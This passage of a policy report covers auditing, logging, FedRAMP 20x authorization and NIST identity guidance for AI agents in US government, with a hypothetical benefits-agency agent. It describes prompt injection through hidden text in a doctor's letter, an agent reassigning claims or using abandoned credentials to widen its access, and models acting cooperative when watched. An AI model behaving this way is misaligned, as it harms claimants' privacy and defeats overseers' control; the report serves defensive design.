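Zhao then says that an organization's claim about its agent can be checked only if it includes the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" includes none of these, so an auditor could not check it against the logs.

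In Zhao's worked example, a firm states, "a person approves every external email." The auditable version of this claim covers every email the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 that had an attachment. Before each email was sent, a person must have approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a separate log.

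The auditor finds that all three logs agree on the first email, so it met the policy. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for the second, but the authorization server's complete log contains no permission, so the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. The server's log for the third email was lost when the firm moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed. The gateway shows four emails, but the agent's signed log shows three. The fourth remains unresolved because a person might have sent it from the same account.

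One proven violation refutes such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email in the period. A firm that loses a log therefore can't use the loss as evidence that nothing went wrong. Zhao constructed this case for teaching and did not test the method on a running agent. The proofs also assume that independent records are accurate, which a real auditor would have to verify.

### What an AI record must hold

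Even a complete log is of little use if its entries leave out what an investigator needs. In the benefits case, for example, an investigator can't tell a prompt injection from an uninstructed action using the bare log entries. The agency would need at least the following.

| Part of the record | What the agency keeps | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact version name, or a hash of the model if the agency runs it | Whether behavior changed after an update |
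| Instructions | The full standing instructions and the caseworker's request | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Inputs | The exact text the model received, including any text a person would not see | Whether someone planted instructions |
| Tool calls | The tool, every argument and the result | Which claim changed, which file the agent read and where it sent anything |
| Identity | The running copy of the agent, the caseworker and the permission used | For whom the agent was acting |
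| Decision | Permit or deny, with the facts used | Whether the policy service had correct facts |
| Policy version | The rule in force at that moment | Whether the rule or its application was wrong |

An investigator who has the inputs and tool calls can search the doctor's letter for a hidden instruction to reassign the claim. If there is one, prompt injection is the likely explanation. If none of the inputs contain such an instruction, the agent probably acted without being told to.

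The identity entry needs several parts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, the configured agent, the particular running copy and the authority a person has delegated to it. Thousands of copies can run from the same model and instructions, so the model's name doesn't identify which one acted. An agency that rents its model usually can't compute a hash of it and must trust the provider's version name.

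Investigators can't fill gaps in the logs by rerunning the model, since the same input can produce different outputs, so the agency has to save what the model produced at the time.

Official requirements don't yet go this far. AU-3 doesn't list model versions, instructions or policy versions, so an agency must add them itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a draft standard for agent identity that lists minimum audit fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A record with only those fields could show that the agent sent an email without showing to whom.

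The log records also have to fit together, even though the provider may hold the model's outputs while the agency's own servers hold the tool calls, decisions and gateway records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) lists fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. The problem came up at three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and in some of the 87 papers the center reviewed. Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for what to monitor and no clear guidance on how to respond to anything unusual.

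The report catalogs difficulties that practitioners described, without measuring how common each one is or explaining how agencies can solve it. Agencies can partly solve the problem of fragmented logs by giving each request an identifier that every component copies into its own log entry, and by synchronizing the components' clocks. M-26-14 requires accurate, synchronized timestamps, but its minimum requirements don't include a shared identifier.

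### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An agency should keep this text when it can, because it may give an investigator a lead. But the model generates its reasoning in the same way as its other text, and the stated reason may not be the one that produced the action.

Suppose the benefits agent writes, "The claim was assigned to the wrong caseworker, so I corrected it." The investigator can check part of this against the agency's records, which show who the claim was assigned to and whether anyone had reported a mistake. The records can't show whether the agent meant to correct an error or to get the file. A planted instruction could include a plausible explanation for the model to repeat.

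Monitoring may also change what the model writes. Rao and colleagues list detecting deceptive behavior as a barrier to security monitoring, and cite researchers who warn that a model might appear cooperative when it detects that someone is watching. They also cite researchers who found early promise in monitoring models' written reasoning but called for more research on how to do it well. A given explanation may still be true, but an investigator should treat it like a statement from a witness who was involved in the events.

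CISA takes a similar position on AI tools that help analysts review logs. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the Logging Reference Architecture classes the tools' outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. Agencies should preserve the link to the original record so that someone can challenge the result. CISA wrote this about security tools, but the same rule would suit an agent's account of its own actions.

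### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to explain an agent's behavior can itself be dangerous. If the benefits agency logs every input, its log becomes a second copy of the claimants' medical files. Security staff who had no reason to open those files might then be able to search them for at least six months. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify people even when the log omits their names, and that the law may prevent an organization from sharing logs that contain personal data.

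One solution is to put the medical text in a restricted store and only its hash in the main log. An authorized investigator can retrieve the text and use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. When the retention period ends, the agency can delete the text without breaking the chain, because the chain depends only on the hash.

A plain hash doesn't protect information that is easy to guess. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The agency should add a long random value to each item before hashing it, keep that value with the restricted text, and delete both together.

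Logging an agent's inputs can also take up a surprising amount of space. Agent software commonly resends the whole conversation, including every document so far, each time it calls the model. If each of n calls adds d kilobytes of new text, a log that saves every input in full stores

d + 2d + 3d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1)/2

If an agency saves the full input to every call, a task with 50 calls that each add 10 kilobytes takes up 12,750 kilobytes, although it contains only 500 kilobytes of distinct text. The agency can avoid most of this duplication by saving each piece of text once and listing the hashes of the pieces used in each call. It must also save the order of the pieces and any text that the software cut or summarized, or an investigator can't reconstruct what the model received.

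CISA's architecture is also meant to limit cost by separating logs that analysts must search immediately from those they can retrieve later and those that need unalterable storage as evidence. According to Help Net Security, CISA warns against keeping the only lasting copy in an analysis platform, because such platforms often shorten or reformat records on arrival. At the benefits agency, a platform that removed formatting from the doctor's letter could erase the evidence that one sentence was in white type on a white page.

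## 2025 and 2026: AI services enter federal and defense authorization

An agency that uses a model hosted by a provider relies on the provider to keep intruders off the machines that run it and to log activity on them. FedRAMP assesses these protections. But its original process, which required a sponsoring agency and a written account of every control, took months, and an AI company may replace its model in that time. In March 2025 GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x, and in August FedRAMP began giving AI chatbots priority.

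### From describing controls to running tests

Under the older process, now called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a provider explains in writing how it meets each control, and an assessor tests the service at one point in time. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) proposed dropping these written explanations. Automated tests could then perform most of the assessment of a simple cloud service and run continuously.

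A *key security indicator* is a short statement of an outcome that the provider must achieve. One indicator is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. The provider decides how to achieve each outcome and writes software that tests whether it has. For Class C, which corresponds to moderate, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator.

For example, a provider might compare every account's permissions with an approved list each night. It might also log in with a test account, try to open a customer's files, and raise an alarm if it succeeds. If an engineer gives a colleague too much access in March, the nightly comparison should find the mistake by the next morning, while an annual assessment might not find it for months.

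However, these tests catch only what the provider has defined as a failure. If the approved list lets every support engineer read customers' prompts, the service will pass every night, so somebody else has to examine the tests. For Class C, an independent assessor must finish its work no more than three months before the provider applies, and the provider must verify the evidence no more than seven days before applying.

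20x also removes the need for an agency sponsor. A new company no longer has to persuade an agency to spend staff time on a product the agency can't yet use. But FedRAMP can now certify a service before any agency with its own data at stake has studied it.

FedRAMP tried the process on low-impact services first. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions by August 2025 but completed only 13 reviews because of unexpected demand. Successful providers received a 12-month Low authorization. A second pilot, for moderate-impact services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions.

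The process is no longer a pilot for most providers. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on August 3, 2026, and for Classes B and C on August 31 (*Propelling Change*, 2026). On November 2, it announced the first full Class C certification under 20x. Class D, for high-impact services, is still in pilot. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028.

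### What the indicators cover

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) groups the indicators under ten themes, including identity, logging, incident response and recovery. It lists related SP 800-53 controls for most indicators.

One access indicator calls for "just-in-time" authorization for both people and software accounts, which means granting a permission when a task requires it rather than permanently. Another calls for secure authentication of software accounts. The provider also needs a central, tamper-resistant system for logs. A separate indicator limits who may read the logs, but FedRAMP marks a version of it as optional. This is unfortunate for AI services because their logs may contain the text that agency staff typed.

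On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP added SC-3 (security function isolation) and AC-6(8) (software with more privileges than its user) to the lists of related controls for the two main access indicators. It also added SC-7(10) (preventing data leaks) to the list for network traffic. None of the three is in the moderate baseline. The change probably doesn't oblige a Class C provider to implement all three in full, because a provider has to achieve the stated outcome and FedRAMP presents the controls only as "related".

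FedRAMP 20x changes how providers prove their security much more than where they must put an access check. None of its identity and access indicators lists AC-24, which covers applying a decision to each request, or AC-25, which covers the reference monitor. Its central logging indicator lists AU-9 but not the enhancement on cryptographic protection, so a provider could call a log tamper-resistant without using a hash chain.

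### AI chatbots go first

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, asked the FedRAMP Board to prioritize AI services. Six days later, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI for "routine and repeated use by federal workers". A service had to meet five criteria:

- It offers features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated account management, role-based access control and real-time analytics.
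- It keeps customers' data separate and guarantees that model information from training on a customer's data will not leave that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main contract schedule.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The criteria suit a chatbot that answers employees' questions. Role-based access control determines which employees may use which features, and data separation keeps each customer's data from other customers. No criterion covers what the AI may do once somebody connects it to a database or an email account.

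FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the priority list on September 2, 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November. The government then shut down, and in December GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still gave January 2026 as the expected date for the first three prioritized Low authorizations. FedScoop reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the second company to receive priority.

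### Which services have authorization

OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets customers build the company's models into their own software, had received a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists it as a Class C pilot certification with a status date of January 9, 2026. FedRAMP granted no authorizations in the Moderate pilot until March 6, so the January date probably comes from an earlier Low authorization.

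The FedRAMP listings *Gemini for Government* and *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* put both products in Class B. Anthropic's *Claude for government* instead describes a product that runs inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's and Google's authorized clouds.

| Service | Level and route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform (OpenAI) | Moderate, Class C, 20x pilot | Announced April 27, 2026 |
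| Gemini for Government (Google) | Low, Class B, 20x | January 21, 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Low, Class B, 20x | Status dated February 1, 2026 |
| Claude for Government (Anthropic) | High, inside Palantir's boundary | In place by July 2026 |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | High, through Amazon's cloud | No date given |
| Claude through Google Vertex AI | High, through Google's cloud | No date given |

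The list will keep growing. At one point after the May 2026 change of terms, the FedRAMP Marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them certified through 20x. Recent additions included the AI coding tool Cursor.

An authorization covers a particular service, not the model inside it. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Enterprise, which it sells through Amazon's online marketplace, is not FedRAMP authorized, although Claude models are available in authorized environments elsewhere. An agency that checks only the name "Claude" could therefore buy an unauthorized product. Even when a service is listed, procurement rules and policy at the time determine whether an agency may buy from the company.

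Because the benefits system is rated Moderate, the agency would need considerably more evidence than a Low assessment provides before sending medical files to a Class B service.

### What remains for the agency

If the benefits agency builds its AI agent on OpenAI's API, it can use the authorization to learn something about how OpenAI manages employee access, its network, its logs and incident response. That information is useful because an intruder at OpenAI could read the medical text in every request.

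An agency that uses a certified provider still has to set and enforce limits on what its AI agent may read, change and send. The provider's certification remains valid even if the agency gives the agent an account that can open every file. OpenAI acknowledges that use of its products remains subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions.

The authorization also does not establish how the model behaves. None of the ten themes covers whether a model follows instructions hidden in a doctor's letter or tries another route when a gateway refuses its request, so an assessor could find that a service meets every indicator even if its model does both. The agency would have to test the model with the agency's own tools and documents, because a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently when it can change records.

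What an agency can do with an AI service also depends on which features the authorization covers. A copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the government version of ChatGPT supports only Chat mode. This limits the tasks an employee can delegate to it, but an agency can still build an agent with the API.

Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (July 2026) announced public test versions of two agents in the company's High environment. Claude Code writes and modernizes software, and Claude Cowork works directly with files on an employee's desktop, including casework. Administrators can set configuration defaults, which helps, but "High" describes the environment that delivers the product, so a benefits office still has to decide which folders Cowork should be able to open.

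These products also change after authorization. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, providers notify customers of significant changes instead of requesting approval, and OpenAI plans to add features through this process. A provider might therefore give a chat service the ability to act on other systems without needing a new authorization for the change. The agency has to read the notices and decide whether its own approval still covers what the service can do.

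### Speed and caution

Officials have a good argument for assessing AI services quickly. Federal employees want these tools, and some will use them even if no one has assessed them. GAO's 2019 audit of cloud use suggests that a slow process doesn't prevent the use of unassessed services. A quick assessment at least gives agencies some evidence about the provider.

Supporters also believe that the new evidence is better. In GSA's announcement of the AI initiative, then deputy administrator Stephen Ehikian said 20x shortened the process from months to a few weeks and gave "a deeper understanding" of providers' security choices. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by a participant in the first pilot, describes the old approach as manual and tied to one point in time, and argues that it struggled to keep pace with modern cloud development. OpenAI said it did not have to choose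 between speed and rigor. GSA runs the program and OpenAI wanted its approval, so neither is neutral, but a nightly test does find some mistakes that an annual one misses.

In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) put the time from submission to authorization at 30 days or less. That figure excludes the provider's preparation beforehand and the agency's own decision afterward, so part of the gain in speed is easy to misread.

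One reason for caution is that FedRAMP has few people to check the evidence. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that the program's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million and that it was down to 28 employees after losing about 50. GSA warned that concentrating on AI services would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. Automation may let a small staff review more services, but people still have to check whether a provider's tests are too easy to pass.

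That job falls largely to the assessors. In its recap of the moderate pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors valued the collaboration but were unclear about how deep their testing should go and how much it should cover, and it concluded that they needed more guidance. The same recap praised the pilot for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance". Both comments describe providers' freedom to design their own tests, which may be stronger or weaker than those a checklist would require.

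Agencies may also rely too heavily on the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP Unveils Next Phase of Modernization* reports that the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, encouraged agencies to reuse authorizations unless additional risk justified another review. Reuse makes sense for the provider's servers, which don't become less secure because a second agency uses them. But an agent with access to medical files poses the kind of additional risk he allowed for, and an agency under pressure to adopt AI quickly may overlook it.

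It is too early to judge 20x by its results, because the first full Class C certification came only in November 2026. On the available evidence, faster assessment of providers seems a reasonable risk if assessors read the tests closely. It does not speed up the agency's own work on access and model behavior, where a rushed deployment is most likely to go wrong.

### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay could help an agency with that work by listing the controls an AI system needs beyond its baseline. NIST opened a concept paper for comment on August 14, 2025, and its project covers five use cases:

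1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model.
2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, as when a system screens job applications.
3. Using a single AI agent.
4. Using several agents that work together.
5. Security controls for AI developers.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. In a multi-agent system, they also coordinate with one another. A separate use case for multi-agent systems makes sense because checking each agent's permissions separately may miss a leak, such as when one agent reads a claimant's file and passes the contents to another agent that sends email.

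NIST began with predictive AI and in January 2026 issued an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop (NIST, 2026). Its two examples are predicting when equipment will need repair and screening résumés. The outline assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, then explains how to apply some of those controls to AI and adds others. Three of the controls show how far the approach carries over to agents.

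**AC-6 (least privilege)** is already in the moderate baseline. The outline applies it to people and to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. NIST suggests giving separate identities to training pipelines, monitoring agents and the services that run models, and restricting service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. For the benefits agency, this would rule out several agents using one account to open claims, and it would help investigators tell from the log which agent acted.

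**SC-7(10) (prevent exfiltration)** is not in the moderate baseline. NIST wants organizations to stop attackers from extracting information about a model or its training data, for instance by asking it carefully chosen questions. It suggests testing for such leaks, more often where the data is sensitive. This is useful for a model trained on medical records, but an agent creates a different danger because it can read a file and send it out through an ordinary tool, even if no one extracts information from the model itself.

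**SI-3(8) (detect unauthorized commands)** is also an addition to the moderate baseline. NIST recommends checking a model's input for system commands, much as security tools check for "SQL injection", in which an attacker types database commands into a form. That works fairly well when the input should be a temperature reading, but a language model can treat any ordinary sentence as an instruction. A filter can't reject every sentence in a doctor's letter that makes a request, because doctors write such sentences all the time.

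NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete. It proposes further controls, including access enforcement, event logging, process isolation and SC-32, which covers dividing a system into separate parts, but not AC-24, AC-25 or SC-3. NIST asked reviewers whether to assume the moderate baseline and whether to write controls that SP 800-53 doesn't yet contain, so a later overlay could still require stronger separation.

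NIST intended to publish drafts of the series' overview and predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), followed by volumes on generative AI and developers, and finally one on single and multiple agents. It planned to finalize all of them in 2027 if resources allowed. On October 20, 2026, NIST's project page still listed no draft overlay for agents, and its most recent technical document was the January outline.

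This order is understandable, since predictive systems are older and easier to describe, but agencies can already buy agents.

A second, higher-level NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework calls for access permissions that follow least privilege and separation of duties, and for logs that support continuous monitoring.

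The profile is voluntary and describes outcomes, while an overlay selects particular controls. A security chief could use the profile to find that nobody manages the permissions of the agency's AI agents. She would still need SP 800-53, and eventually the overlay, to decide what to require of the gateway.

### Defense clouds

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's for cloud services. These requirements vary by *impact level*, which mainly reflects how sensitive the information is. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy protects, such as personnel records. IL5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret.

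Higher levels require more separation. An IL5 service must keep the department's work separate from that of the provider's non-government customers, and an IL6 service runs in a closed environment for classified work. DISA issues provisional authorizations, and each military organization then decides for itself whether to run a system. DISA lists Amazon's GovCloud at IL5 and its Secret Region at IL6. It also lists a product approved only for testing, marked "Not Authorized for Operational Use".

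The same model can have different authorization levels depending on where it is hosted. According to Anthropic, customers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock at IL5 and in Amazon's Secret Region at IL6, while the version on Google's Vertex AI has FedRAMP High but not IL5. Claude Code has the level of the cloud region where the customer runs it.

These levels separate environments from each other but don't limit which data an agent can reach within its own environment. An analyst's agent in an IL6 environment should have no route to the public internet, which greatly reduces the harm from a prompt injection meant to make it send files to a stranger. The agent might still read Secret files that its analyst has no need to see, unless the organization puts an enforcement point in front of those files. The department's zero-trust targets address that problem more directly than its cloud levels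 do.

Congress added AI security requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 directs the Defense Department to adopt an AI security policy that covers threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and data leaks, along with standards for auditing and monitoring. Section 1513 directs it to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and put those requirements into contracts. Auditing will require useful logs, and preventing data leaks will require control over what a model can reach and where it can send information. But Congress left the choice of controls to the department, so the act doesn't settle whether a permission check may run inside the agent it restricts.

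*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a June 2026 White House memorandum called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. Guarding a model means restricting who can reach it, copy it or tamper with it. An agency could do this well and still give the model too much access to the agency's files.

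## 2026: AI agents become subjects of access control

Before an agency can limit what an AI agent can access, it has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. Agencies built their identity systems for people, who work at human speed and can answer for their actions, and for ordinary programs, which can run continuously but do the same thing every time. An AI agent can also run continuously, but it decides what to do as it goes. NIST and the security agencies spent much of 2026 working out how to treat agents.

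### Why agents fit the existing rules badly

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use somebody's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents and identity, describes this as a common pattern. If the benefits agent logs in as the caseworker, it can open everything she can, and the database records her name against every file the agent reads. The same thing happens when an employee installs an agent on her own computer and runs it under her account, except that the agency may not even know the agent exists.

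Instead of sharing a password with the agent, an agency may give it an API key or a bearer token. Both work for whoever presents them, so neither proves which agent is calling. An API key also tends to give access to a whole service, even when the agent needs only one file. People often leave these credentials in configuration files and logs, and NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find abandoned ones and use them to gain more access.

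Long sessions also cause problems. A caseworker's session ends when she goes home, but an agent can exist for a few seconds or indefinitely, and anyone who runs it can copy it many times. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, had hoped to extend its list of identity risks to agents but found that it needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The new list includes credentials that last longer than their agent and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its authorization stays the same. An agency's agent could drift in this way as soon as a provider adds a tool to a certified chat service.

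Permissions are harder to check when agents call other agents. Suppose the benefits agent can't read scanned letters, so it calls a second agent to convert them to text. The second agent serves the whole agency and can open every scan in the database. When it requests a scan, the database receives only that agent's credential, which doesn't identify the caseworker who started the task or the claim she had open. The request is valid, but nobody has checked it against her permissions. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with one more agent between the user and the database. In Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM*, KuppingerCole analysts call the authorization in such cases "ambiguous" under most current systems. Ping Identity, which sells identity software for agents, commissioned their research, but the problem follows from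 how the credentials work.

Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody has specified an agent's tasks, and it is even harder because the agent may try several routes to one goal. If the agency grants too little access, the agent stalls or keeps requesting more.

NIST acknowledges in its post that security staff have dealt with most of these problems for decades. Agents make the problems worse because they are more numerous and act faster. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, told NIST that people and agents now expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

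### Two names on each request

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests a sensible way to choose an agent's identity in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the whole organization should have its own identity, with permissions for that job. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets, which can read the queue but can change only labels and routing. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each of its requests should carry that person's identity as well. It can then do only what both of them may do:

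effective access = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The benefits agent works for one caseworker at a time. If she may open any part of her 40 assigned claims, and the agent may read the medical evidence but not the bank details in any claim, then the agent can read only the medical evidence in those 40 claims when working for her. If the permission also names the task, the agent can read the medical evidence only in the one claim the task concerns. Access is the intersection of these sets of permissions, and each further agent in a chain adds another set, so access can shrink but not grow. This works only if every agent passes on the earlier identities and the database checks all of them.

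Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. He is writing about software infrastructure, but the idea also solves a problem the benefits agency has had from the start, which is that its agent can give itself access by editing the facts the rule depends on. With the permissions separated, the agent could propose a new assignment for a claim, but a supervisor would have to approve it before the assignment field changed.

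A proxy can keep credentials away from the agent by attaching them to each request on its way out. But a proxy that does this for any request the agent makes is another confused deputy. If all the agents share one credential behind the proxy, no one can tell from the logs which agent made a request. An agency also gains very little by storing its secrets in a vault on the agent's own machine. In Help Net Security, Thakker advises giving the proxy its own limits, including a list of approved destinations.

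### What NIST asked, and what it heard

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on how to secure AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the responses. Respondents treated prompt injection as the leading threat. Perplexity, the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, and the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model.

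AI developers agreed with Elastic and CrowdStrike that more security was needed. Their support is more telling because Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products. The filings also cited evidence that attackers who adapt to a defense can get past protections against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90 percent of the time. An agency therefore can't count on the model to refuse when someone is seriously trying to fool it, although the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary documents.

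NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with technology companies, addressed the narrower subject of identity in a concept paper it opened for comment on February 5. In the paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to identify an agent, how to prove its identity, what it may do and for whom, and how to keep a tamper-proof record of its actions. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and whether a policy can change when an agent gets new tools mid-task.

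One of their questions is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An access rule that relied on stated intent would in effect be a guardrail, because the model writes the statement.

The planned scope was limited to agents inside an organization that help staff, analyze security data or develop software. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't have helped the benefits agency with a claimant's own AI agent filling in a form. It also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. That exclusion is reasonable for a project about actions, but a system that only reads and answers can still reveal a file to the wrong employee.

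Booth and colleagues wanted to build on existing standards where possible. The main standards they named, together with those in NIST's August post, fit the problems fairly well.

| Standard | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | Shared or borrowed logins |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens for limited access on someone's behalf | Lending an agent a password |
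| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Makes the holder of a token prove that it also has the right key | Stolen tokens |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail | Access to a whole service |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry authorization through a chain of services | Lost delegation |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Credentials that outlive their agent |
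| AuthZEN | Gives programs a common way to consult an outside decision point | Permission checks inside each application |

The tools for single agents are the most mature. Developers are still working out how to use Transaction Tokens to carry authorization through a chain of people and agents, where an ordinary token loses the most information.

The NCCoE received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that more favored adapting them. The center also decided to cover consumer uses, which the concept paper had put off. Consumer uses are harder because a bank or a benefits portal has little control over the agents its customers bring and may not be able to tell an agent from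 a person.

### Warnings about delegation and approval

In May, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the software vendor Permit.io, says the NSA's advice covers hidden chains of delegation and agents that start other agents. According to the post, the NSA also warns that nobody may be accountable when several components share a decision and scattered logs make causes hard to trace. The post adds that current OAuth methods can handle one agent acting for one user, if developers implement them carefully, but that problems start when that agent calls another. Permit.io has a product to sell, but its example matches the scanned letters in the benefits case.

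Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does can fail, as Fisher (2026) explains in a post published for NIST on August 27. Attackers already exploit tired users by sending repeated login prompts until someone taps "approve". An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, even without an attacker. If the benefits agent made 200 requests in a day and the caseworker took 15 seconds over each, she would spend 50 minutes approving them. She would probably stop reading long before the end, and the 200 approvals in the log would then be almost no evidence of human review.

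Agents can also ask people for information, including passwords. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, lets an agent request more input from its user during a task. Its documentation warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but a hijacked agent could still ask for it.

NIST mentions "flight plans" as one remedy. A person approves a plan for the whole task, and the agent needs no further approval while it keeps to the plan. The person has to be attentive only once, when they are most likely to be. Something outside the agent must still enforce the plan, because otherwise the person has approved only what the agent said it would do.

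It can also be unclear whether a person gave the approval at all. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, points out that a password or passkey can't show whether the human or the agent used it. iProov's solution is a live face check, which would be tedious for approving 200 requests but might be worthwhile for one payment.

### The ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles on October 27, drawing on responses to the February paper. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

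Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, so it can't use a borrowed login. An investigator can trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, so an agency would grant access for a task and withdraw it afterward. People get involved when the stakes rise, which is a better use of their attention than approving every file.

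Policy separation means keeping an agent's permissions independent of its plans, so that even a bad plan has no effect on what the agent is allowed to do. Security engineers have wanted something close to this since Anderson, and the model's unpredictability is a new reason for it. For the benefits agency, the separation must also cover the facts that the rules depend on, such as a claim's assignment.

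A deterministic access decision depends only on things the agency has specified, and the same inputs always give the same answer:

decision = f(policy version, request, facts)

An auditor who has the policy and the recorded facts can reapply the rule to check the policy service's decision. Repeatability alone would be a weak requirement, because engineers could configure a language model to always give the same answer to the same text, and changing one word might still reverse that answer. The tenet is more useful if a person can also work out the decision by reading the rule. Even then, the rule may be a bad one that the service applies consistently.

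The tenets also call for a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. This requires both a hash chain and a separate logging service, with the gateway supplying the entries. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the mid-October incident practices omit identity records from their list of layers for AI developers to monitor, although agents don't write those records themselves.

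NIST intends the tenets to work together, and gives the confused deputy as an example of an attack that takes four of them to stop. In the benefits case, a doctor's letter could contain hidden instructions for the agent to fetch another claimant's file, along with a convincing medical reason.

1. **Delegation.** The request carries the caseworker's identity, so the policy service checks whether the other claim is hers.
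2. **Least privilege.** The agent's permission covers one claim, so the request fails even if she has both open.
3. **Policy separation.** The agent can't rewrite the rule or reassign the claim and try again.
4. **Deterministic decisions.** The rule doesn't take the medical reason as an input, so it makes no difference how convincing it is.

Without the third, the agent could get around the first, and without the fourth, it might use persuasion to get past all of them. Even with all four, the hidden text can still influence what the agent writes about the file it was supposed to read.

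The tenets are stricter than the controls agencies must select by default. For example, the moderate baseline lets an agency put the permission check inside the agent's software, which policy separation would rule out. But the tenets are in a blog post, so an assessor can't fail a system for not meeting them. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it wants organizations to apply them according to the risk of what the agent does. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and then a voluntary practice guide with working examples. Until then, an authorizing official can at least ask the agency's engineers which of the ten tenets their agent meets.

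### Omega: a policy check the agent can't reach

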